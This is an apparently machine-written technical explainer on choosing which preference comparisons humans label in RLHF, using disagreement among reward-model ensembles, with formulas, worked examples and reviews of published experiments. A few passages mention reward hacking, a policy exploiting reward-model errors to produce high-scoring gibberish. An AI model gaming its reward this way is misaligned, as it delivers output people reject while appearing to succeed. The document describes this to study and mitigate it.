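# Using disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons humans label

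## Preference labels, reward models and the reason to choose comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer. Labellers read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to score any response, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. RLHF needs thousands of judgements, often tens of thousands or more, and collecting them takes time and money. One way to reduce the number is to train several reward models for the same task and ask people to label only the pairs on which the models disagree.

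### From comparisons to scores

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example responses that people wrote. These examples are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to copy. Comparing two responses is much easier than writing an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and recommended checking a current source. The labeller picked the second answer.

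A prompt with two responses is a preference pair, or comparison, and the labeller's judgement of which response is better is its label. Some labellers also record how much better it is, as they did on the eight-point scale Anthropic used in its early work. Nathan Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers still reduce such scales to a binary signal before they train a reward model. He also notes that the chosen response need not be correct, or even good, only better than the alternative shown.

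To get from verdicts to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the first response scores 3 and the second scores 2, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward score means nothing on its own. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

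Training uses the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

With scores of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of these losses over all comparisons. Each label pushes the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. Here, a label for the first response widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a label for the second narrows it with strength 0.73. If about 73 labellers in every 100 choose the first response, these pushes cancel at a gap of 1.

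The formula assumes that all labellers judge on one shared scale, with random error. Real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that give each labeller a reliability parameter, but the single scale remains the standard assumption.

Developers usually build a reward model by copying a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a new part that outputs one number. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained the whole copied network on comparisons. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, froze the copied part and trained only a small network on top of it. Both approaches need far fewer labels because the reward model starts with what the language model has already learned about text. Gleave and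 Irving cite earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, who used 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue text in a given style. People preferred its output to the original model's 88% of the time.

### From scores to behaviour

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, since it acts as a rule for producing responses. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

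The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of the high-scoring ones in small steps. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that moves too far can produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would reject, and Gleave and Irving point to an earlier run that ended in high-scoring gibberish.

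Instead of training the policy, Dwaracherla and colleagues drew a number of responses from the unchanged language model and kept the one with the highest score, which approximates the effect of policy training with much less computation. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, update the policy directly from the comparisons without a reward model. Selection by disagreement among reward models applies to methods that use one.

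The policy's responses change as it trains, so labels on old responses become less useful. Lambert says developers work on the assumption that the best preference data comes from the model family being trained, though he notes that the evidence for this is not well documented. If the assumption is right, a developer cannot buy one dataset and reuse it for every later model.

### What a label costs

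Gleave and Irving estimated that labelling 100,000 comparisons would take over four years of full-time work. They assumed five minutes per comparison and a working year of 2,080 hours (40 hours a week for 52 weeks), so the labelling would take 8,333 hours. The number of comparisons is realistic, since Stiennon and colleagues used somewhat fewer than 100,000 to train a model whose summaries beat the human-written reference summaries.

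The five minutes are an assumption, and more recent timings are both shorter and longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A verdict alone took them just under a minute, and a verdict followed by a spoken explanation took about six minutes. At one minute each, 100,000 verdicts would take a little under ten months of work, compared with four years at five minutes each. However, the timing for verdicts alone excludes idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, so it understates paid time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on tens of millions of pairs, fewer than 20 annotators spent between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair. They finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so 100,000 pairs would take 33 to 50 weeks at that rate.

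Labelling prices vary even more than labelling times. The Skywork pairs cost an estimated 0.10 to 0.70 dollars each, or 10,000 to 70,000 dollars per 100,000. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling platform paid 3,603 people in five countries between 28 and 90 dollars an hour. At those rates, 100,000 five-minute comparisons would cost 230,000 to 750,000 dollars. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a data company typically paid the legal experts it recruited 100 to 150 dollars an hour, and the same number of comparisons would cost at least 830,000 dollars. Halving the number of labels would therefore save a few thousand dollars in one project and several hundred thousand in another, so the case for choosing comparisons carefully is strongest when the labellers have to be experts.

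Labs usually buy this work from outside companies. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. For mathematics or code, they must book labellers weeks ahead.

Language models can now compare responses far more cheaply than humans, and Lambert reports that in academic work AI feedback performs about as well as human preference data. He also reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they do not regard the two as interchangeable. In the Skywork results, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial human-labelled set produced almost no gain, while curated pairs produced steady improvement. This counts against simply adding more data, but it concerns the quality of labels more than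 the choice of which pairs to label, so it only loosely supports selection.

Gleave and Irving also point out that a project needing fewer labels can spend more time on each one. When Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the resulting model learned to copy the opening sentences of the article. They blamed labellers under time pressure, who took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

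### Choosing what to ask

The default is passive sampling, in which labellers receive pairs drawn at random. Active learning instead selects the unlabelled items whose labels should help most. An acquisition function scores each candidate pair by the expected usefulness of its label, and the highest-scoring pair goes to a labeller. Researchers usually state the benefit as label efficiency, the ratio of the numbers of labels that two methods need to reach the same performance.

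Choosing which comparisons to label can help only if some labels are more informative than others, as they are under the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues show this with Fisher information, a measure of how much can be learned about a model's parameters from an observation. For a simple reward model, the information in one comparison grows with the difference between the two responses' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference probability. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and below 0.007 when $p$ is 0.993. Other things being equal, the comparison with the nearly certain outcome therefore provides less than a thirtieth as much information as the evenly balanced one.

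A model's prediction can be near 0.5 because the model lacks data or because people disagree about the pair. More labels help only in the first case, so the learner should not always ask about the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5. Query-by-committee, an idea older than today's language models, looks for pairs where data is missing. The learner trains several models, called the members of an ensemble, on the labels it has and asks about the items on which they disagree most. The reasoning is that if models fit the same data and still differ on a new item, the data does not determine the answer for that item. With reward models, a common acquisition function is the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities.

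Counting only the number of labels can make any such method look more efficient than it is. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that queries chosen purely for their information may be hard for a person to answer. If the chosen pairs take twice as long to judge, halving the number of labels saves no labelling time.

A selection rule may choose a pair that nobody has labelled, so many experiments replace people with a simulated labeller, a large reward model trained on human data. Dwaracherla and colleagues built theirs on Gemini Pro, which is much larger than the Gemini Nano model under the learner's reward model, so that the simulated choices would be too complex for the learner to represent exactly. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took the same approach, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for the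 simulator and a smaller Gemma model for the learner. In both cases the simulator scores the two responses, converts the scores to a Bradley–Terry probability and draws the choice at random with that probability. This method is repeatable and costs less than human labelling. However, it guarantees that the Bradley–Terry assumption is true and replaces people who differ with one consistent scale, so savings measured this way may be smaller with real labellers.

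The learner can choose comparisons at two points. In pool selection, it chooses which pairs to send for labelling from a fixed set of prompts with ready-made response pairs. Researchers can test this without a simulator by taking a fully labelled dataset, hiding the labels, and revealing only those for the pairs the learner selects. But the learner can do no better than the best pairs in the pool, and Gleave and Irving caution that such tests may understate the benefit of choosing comparisons, because newly written pairs might be more informative than any in the pool.

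In response selection, prompts arrive at random and the learner decides which responses to compare. Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, which gives 4,950 possible pairs, and sent one pair to the labeller. The learner has far more pairs to choose from for each prompt than a pool method does, but can't control which prompts come up. A pool method typically aims for a reward model that is accurate across the whole collection, while response selection can concentrate on the candidates most likely to be best, which are the ones a tuned policy would produce.

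Timing limits both. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated their reward model after every 32 labels, and Asghari and colleagues after every 64. A company that delivers labels once a week returns thousands at a time, and researchers have to choose every pair in the batch before they see any of its labels.

Reported gains vary widely. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble of reward models did no better than choosing them at random. Asghari and colleagues matched a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000 simulated labels using fewer than 20,000, although their algorithm changed several things besides the choice of responses. These results leave open whether disagreement among reward models identifies the comparisons worth paying humans to label.

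## What disagreement between reward models measures

Selecting pairs by disagreement makes sense only if the reward models disagree because they lack data (epistemic uncertainty), and not because labellers' opinions are really divided (aleatoric uncertainty).

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose 60% of labellers would choose response A over response B. With only a handful of similar comparisons to train on, a reward model might estimate that share anywhere between 30% and 90%, and this range is epistemic uncertainty. Thousands of comparisons would bring the estimate close to 60%, but the model would still mispredict about 40% of individual choices because of aleatoric uncertainty.

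Human preference labels contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. If two labellers judge independently and every pair is equally contested, each labeller picks the more popular response with a probability of only about 0.72 to 0.85. Real pairs vary in how contested they are, and Gleave and Irving concluded that in their data on summaries this variation was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

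Whether uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on what the model can observe. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, recommends collecting more labelled examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. For comparisons, this could mean recording who labelled each one. If half the labels come from novices who prefer A and half from experts who prefer B, a reward model without that information will predict an even split, however many labels it is trained on.

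### Four measures and one example

A single reward model gives one probability for a pair, which cannot show where the uncertainty comes from. An ensemble gives several. Let $p_k$ be the probability that member $k$ of $K$ assigns to response A winning, and let $\bar p$ be the average over members. Three of the four common measures use the binary entropy

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

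which expresses in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 bit at $p=0.5$, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0 at 1.

The variance of the preference probability is

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2.$$

Gleave and Irving used it as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers call the rule that selects the pair with the largest variance infomax.

Vote entropy reduces each member's prediction to a vote for the response with the higher score. If a share $v$ of the members votes for A, the vote entropy is $h(v)$. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) extends the idea from two responses to twenty. Each member votes for its highest-scoring response to a prompt. The labeller labels the prompts with widely scattered votes, and the ensemble labels the rest.

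Some work instead uses the variance of the votes, $v(1-v)$, which for two responses ranks pairs exactly as vote entropy does. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) defines disagreement this way, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes the variance of the predicted label as the most common acquisition function based on uncertainty. In this literature, "variance" can mean the variance of the votes or of the probabilities, and the two can rank pairs differently.

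Predictive entropy, $h(\bar p)$, treats the ensemble as one averaged model. It is largest when the average is closest to 0.5.

Mutual information subtracts the members' own uncertainty from that total:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k).$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues proposed this measure as an acquisition function in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) and called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Melo and colleagues apply the same formula to ensembles of preference models. The average entropy that the formula subtracts is the aleatoric part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model as the true one removes the epistemic uncertainty, so any uncertainty left in its predictions must be aleatoric.

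Four members might give these probabilities for three pairs (entropies and mutual information in bits):

| Pair | Probabilities that A wins | Variance | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agreed tie | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | depends on how ties break | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
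| 3, same side | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both the agreed tie and the split pair because the models' predicted probabilities average 0.5 in each case. Mutual information is 0 bits for the agreed tie and 0.53 bits for the split pair.

Mutual information also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about which member is right. If the four members start with equal weight, Bayes' rule updates those weights after a label. On the split pair, a label for A raises the combined weight of the two members at 0.9 from 50% to 90%, and a label for B lowers it to 10%. On the agreed tie, every member gave the label the same probability, so the weights don't change. On the same-side pair, a label for A raises the combined weight of the two members at 0.9 from 50% to 60%, and a label for B lowers it to 20%. The ensemble's average probability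 that A wins is 75%, so the larger shift is less likely, and the expected reduction in uncertainty is only 0.09 bits.

Vote entropy is zero for the same-side pair even though the members' predictions range from 0.6 to 0.9. This is reasonable if the reward model only has to identify the better response, since all four members rank the same one higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that a measure of this type, which is zero whenever the plausible models agree on the most likely label, worked well for active learning in classification.

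Votes work less well when labels are noisy. If two members predict 0.51 and two predict 0.49, vote entropy is 1 bit but mutual information is 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues compared these measures on small classification and preference datasets, using Gaussian processes (statistical models that give a probability distribution over functions) instead of neural networks. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, predictive entropy and committee votes both did poorly, because neither separates a noisy point from one that more labels would resolve. On many of the real datasets, predictive entropy did as well as mutual information, which they took as a sign that those datasets had little noise. Preference data for language models looks more like the noisy case, since labellers agree 60% to 75% of the time.

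Variance and mutual information can also differ. If two members assign a probability of 0.45 and two assign 0.55, the variance is 0.0025, the same as when two assign 0.89 and two assign 0.99. The mutual information is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.037 bits in the second. It is higher in the second because the less likely label has a probability of 11% under two members and 1% under the other two, so observing that label would strongly favor the first two.

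These measures capture ignorance only indirectly. Mutual information presumes a probability distribution over the model's parameters, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, but an ensemble provides only a few trained networks. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures divergence between models rather than ignorance. For example, four untrained reward models that score all responses about equally would predict roughly 0.5 for every pair, so their mutual information would be near zero, as it would for a pair that thousands of labellers had split evenly on.

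### Raw scores and preference probabilities

All four measures use preference probabilities because members' raw scores are not comparable. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 2, and another scores them 13 and 12. The members differ by 10 on each response, but both predict that the first response wins with probability 0.73, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between the two scores. Training on comparisons therefore does not push the members toward a common zero. Houlsby and colleagues make the same point about their preference model and do all their inference on the difference between the two scores.

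Some current methods still measure spread in raw scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for generating preference data, uses the standard deviation of the members' rewards for a response to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In the example above, this would be 5 for each response, although the members make identical predictions. The estimate is reliable only if something other than the comparison loss keeps the members' scores at a common level. One remedy would be to subtract each member's average score on a fixed set of responses.

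Taking the variance of the score gap removes the offset, and Singhal and colleagues use this variance when they choose the second response of a pair. However, the gap can vary a lot while the predicted probability hardly changes. Two members with gaps of 5 and 10 predict 0.993 and 0.99995, so they agree. Two members with gaps of −0.5 and 0.5 predict 0.38 and 0.62, so they favour different responses. The variance of the gap is 25 times larger for the first two members, but the variance of the probability is more than a thousand times larger for the second two.

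### The argument for labelling where members disagree

In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011, first published in 1999), Argamon-Engelson and Dagan argue that new data about a model's parameter is most useful when the current estimate is uncertain because data is scarce, the model's classifications are sensitive to the parameter, and the parameter affects a large share of examples. Applied to reward models, the argument is that committee members disagree where data is scarce, that labels there reduce error, and that this error matters for the policy.

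A coin example illustrates the claim that members differ where data are thin. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan use a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. After 20 flips with 11 heads, about a third of the plausible models would still predict tails, so a committee drawn from them will often disagree. After 2,000 flips with 1,100 heads, practically none would. The committee then agrees on heads and is wrong 45% of the time, and more flips would not reduce that error. A single model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 looks equally uncertain at both stages.

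This reasoning assumes that committee members are random draws from the models consistent with the data. Developers usually build a reward-model ensemble by training one architecture several times from different random starting weights, and these runs may not cover the range of plausible models. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, the rank correlation between variance and actual error was at most 0.36.

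When people are evenly split over two responses, reward models that have learned of the split all predict a probability of about 0.5 that the first is preferred. Variance and mutual information then no longer select the pair, but predictive entropy still ranks it first. Before the models have learned of the split, four of them may predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and mutual information ranks the pair highly even though its label is equally likely to go either way. If the models are fixed and labels only change their weights, one label for each response leaves the four equally weighted, as they began, because each model gave one label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Mutual information would then select the pair again. Retraining the models moves their predictions towards 0.5, but this can take several labels, and the policy gains little from a more accurate estimate that two responses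 are about equally good.

Singhal and colleagues filter out such pairs by dropping any for which the average entropy of the members' predictions exceeds 0.87 bits. For a single prediction, that means a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The filter would remove the agreed tie and keep the split pair. Without the filter, performance fell slightly in the later part of training. But their simulated labeller always gave the same verdict on the same pair, so the experiment had no label noise and provides little evidence about the filter's value with human labellers.

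Whether the error matters depends on which responses the policy produces. Members may disagree strongly about two strings of random characters because nothing in the training data resembles them, but a sensible policy would never produce either one. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan guard against this by drawing examples one at a time from the natural distribution and deciding whether to label each, so common cases come up often. A rule that takes the highest-scoring pairs from a whole pool can instead use up its labeling budget on unusual pairs.

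In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent to cross a square to reach a goal. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement mostly picked behaviour that the agent's current policy rarely produced. The agent learned faster when the comparisons came from its recent behaviour. In simulated locomotion tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from all past behaviour also made performance worse.

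For language models, the obvious remedy is to choose comparisons between responses the current policy has just generated. But strange text can become relevant later if the policy drifts towards high-scoring gibberish. Labels on that gibberish would then correct a reward-model error that the policy is exploiting.

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the members share. Suppose all four have learned to favour long answers and assign a probability of 0.9 that a long wrong answer is better than a short correct one. Variance, vote entropy and mutual information are all zero, and predictive entropy is only 0.47 bits. But if a human preferred the short answer, the loss gradient on each member's score gap would have magnitude 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, so this label would be among the most corrective available.

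*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members showed similar error patterns. Members from separate pretraining runs generalised better than members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which suggests that they shared fewer mistakes. Disagreement does not reveal mistakes that all members share, but labels on randomly drawn pairs uncover them as often as they occur, so there is good reason to keep some random pairs in every batch.

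### Near-ties as the informative pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue instead that the most useful pairs are those where the two responses are close in quality. They treat learning as finding the preferred response in every pair, which requires only the sign of each score gap. Suppose the data place one pair's gap between 1 and 5 and another's between −0.3 and 0.7. The first interval is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair because its interval includes zero, whereas a rule based only on interval width would choose the first.

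The simplest near-tie rule selects pairs whose average prediction is closest to 0.5, which is the same as ranking by predictive entropy. Mutual information subtracts the mean member entropy from predictive entropy, so the two rules give the same ranking when that mean is the same for every pair. Houlsby and colleagues note the special case of labels without noise, where each member is certain and the mean is zero. The rankings diverge when some pairs are much more contested than others, as in Gleave and Irving's summaries.

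For members whose predictions differ only slightly, an approximation shows how the two views combine:

$$I \approx 0.72\;\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_k),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the score gap under member $k$ and $I$ is in bits. The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the one that appears in the Fisher information of a comparison, and it is largest at a tie. The variance of the gap measures disagreement. If that variance is the same for every pair, mutual information selects the nearest ties. If all pairs are equally close to a tie, it selects the ones with most disagreement. A tie on which all members agree is worth nothing.

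Zhao and Jun's practical rule also combines the two, ranking pairs by the confidence width of the gap minus the gap's estimated size. Their theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie. For a nearly tied pair, the number of labels needed to establish which response people prefer grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes roughly 100 times as many labels as a gap of 1. Human labellers may be almost evenly divided on many pairs, so a rule that selects only for near-ties could use many of the labels on differences too small to affect the policy.

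## Reward models trained from scratch for control tasks and games

Choosing comparisons by disagreement was first used in deep learning on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games without access to the real score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers and trained the agent on the learned reward while they continued to collect comparisons. Earlier work had mostly learned rewards from hand-coded features in much simpler settings.

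### The original ensemble and its ablation

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models. To make the members differ, they trained each one on its own sample of the labelled comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so each sample repeated some comparisons and left out about 37% of them. Each member scored a clip by adding up the rewards it predicted for every step, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the totals for two clips into the probability that the labeller would prefer one over the other. The training also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answered at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

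For every pair of clips they sent to a labeller, they drew ten candidate pairs from the agent's behaviour. Each of the three reward models in the ensemble predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and they sent the labeller the pairs with the highest variance across the models. Shin and colleagues interpret this as the variance of the models' votes. If so, the measure was very coarse, because three models can only agree or split two to one.

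Contractors labelled 700 pairs for a typical robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Each label took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 labels, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. Even with simulated labels, the agents improved substantially on Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on either game.

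These results don't show how much the choice of comparisons contributed to the method's success. Christiano and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time. One version picked comparisons at random. Another trained a single reward model and also picked at random, since it had no ensemble to measure disagreement with. The labels came from a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. The results are averages of five runs per robotics task and three per game.

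In some tasks, choosing by variance performed worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose by the expected value of the information in the answer. Collecting comparisons throughout training had a clearer benefit. When they collected every comparison at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

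### Disagreement, entropy and random choice

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, with simulated teachers that imitate human failings. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses between clips with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one gives extra weight to the end of a clip. Others can skip a pair or judge its two clips equal.

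They compared selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per rule. The disagreement rule used the variance of the preference probabilities from three networks. The entropy rule used the predictive entropy of a single network. A coverage rule ignored uncertainty and picked pairs that were far apart. Disagreement and entropy both beat random selection, while coverage did no better than random and made selection slower. Because the entropy rule needed only one network, the result supports asking about uncertain pairs more than it supports training an ensemble.

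When the teacher could call ties, it did so more often on the pairs chosen for uncertainty, yet the agents still earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs are informative enough to make up for the ties. This fits Zhao and Jun's argument for near-ties, but letting the teacher record a tie probably helps. The reward model can learn from one recorded tie that the gap is small. If a labeller has to pick one of two equal clips, the choice is random, and the model needs many such answers to learn the same thing.

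The selection test covered only one robot, and Lee and colleagues report that the effects of design choices varied with the task. The two learning algorithms they benchmarked used disagreement to select pairs, and both often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

Shin and colleagues tested more tasks, using a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour instead of an agent that keeps acting. They first checked whether the usual tasks could be used to tell a good reward model from a bad one, and found that many could not. On several datasets, agents trained with a constant reward did about as well as agents trained with the real one, because the algorithms mostly copied the recorded behaviour. Shin and colleagues therefore focused on five tasks where a constant or zero reward clearly hurt performance.

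Their ensemble had seven networks that differed only in their random seeds, which they found was enough to produce diverse reward functions. They also tried dropout, which trains one network and switches off a random part of its last layer for each prediction, and they treated thirty such predictions as the outputs of thirty models. For each method they tested two selection rules, vote disagreement and information gain (the mutual information defined earlier). The scores below are averages of three runs, where 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the real reward and 0 is that of a random agent.

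| Task | Random choice | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

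In Shin and colleagues' results, ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks. Random choice did better on merging traffic, although they write in their discussion that ensemble disagreement did better on all five. Dropout beat random choice in only one of ten attempts.

There were only three runs, and the size of the gain depends on how they are averaged. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which gives less weight to extreme runs. By that measure, the advantage of disagreement falls from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 for the running robot, but grows for the kitchen robot. The gain also depends on the algorithm that trains the agent. With a different algorithm, random choice beat ensemble disagreement on both mazes, 87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1.

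Selecting comparisons by disagreement improved the reward model more consistently than it improved the agent. After ten rounds of selection, the disagreement-trained reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than the one trained on randomly chosen comparisons in all six tasks where accuracy was measured. In the medium maze, it was right 78.3% of the time, against 68.6%. It was also more accurate on merging traffic (88.1% against 84.1%), but the resulting agent was worse, so a better reward model didn't reliably produce a better agent.

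Selection by disagreement also needs some labels to get started. For the running robot, its advantage over random choice was largest when training began with 50 randomly chosen comparisons, and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few for the ensemble to estimate disagreement, while 100 chosen at random are already enough to train a good reward model.

The researchers also tested the selection rules with human labels. Six participants each labelled 100 pairs in the medium maze, and each rule then picked 15 from each participant's 100. Agents trained on randomly picked labels averaged 119.75 on the task's own score, and agents trained on labels picked by disagreement averaged 117.25. With all 600 labels in one pool, the averages were 122.5 and 122.6. The gain in the simulated experiments did not appear with human labels. Shin and colleagues attribute this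 to the small pools, which is plausible, since a rule that must take 15 pairs out of 100 has little to choose from.

### A probability distribution in place of the ensemble

An ensemble takes a lot of computation because each member is a separate network that usually has to be retrained on all the labels whenever new ones arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes Preference EKF, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of one network and updates it after every label.

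A probability distribution over a reward model's weights is hard to store, even for a small network. The reward models in these experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units. For a robot whose state is 17 numbers, that makes 5,377 weights, and a Gaussian distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. Preference EKF allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

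To find the directions, the method first trains the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps and saves the weights along the way. It discards the first 20 snapshots and keeps every second one after that, which leaves 200. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions in which the weights changed most. Any reward model the method considers has the weights

$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

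where $\theta_*$ is the final snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the 200 directions, and $z$ holds 200 coordinates. The method starts with a Gaussian distribution over $z$. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm best known from tracking and navigation, shifts the mean $\mu$ of that distribution:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K\,(y - \hat p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred the first clip and 0 otherwise, $\hat p$ is the model's predicted probability that the labeller would prefer the first clip, and the gain $K$ sets the size of the correction. A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one. The gain depends on the distribution's uncertainty about the pair's score gap, and it shrinks towards zero when $\hat p$ is close to 0 or 1 because of the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which also appears in the Fisher information. The covariance then narrows.

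To choose the next comparison, Preference EKF draws 100 values of $z$ from a distribution, turns each into a reward model and selects the pair with the highest information gain from a pool of 150,000. The method uses the new label only to update that distribution, so it never reuses old labels.

The experiments covered 12 control tasks, with 12 runs per task and 60 labels after the initial eight. A simulated labeller answered with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so roughly 5 to 15% of its answers were wrong. Preference EKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It also predicted held-out comparisons better over the course of training, by a statistically significant 0.05 on a normalised measure of log-likelihood.

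Most of that advantage did not come from choosing comparisons. Choosing by information gain beat random choice by 0.12 for the ensemble, but by only 0.01 for Preference EKF, which was not significant ($p = 0.077$). These averages imply that Preference EKF with randomly chosen comparisons was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with comparisons chosen by information gain. A learner that gets more out of each label can therefore save more labels than a good selection rule. A large gain from selection may also partly reflect a learner that does poorly on random data.

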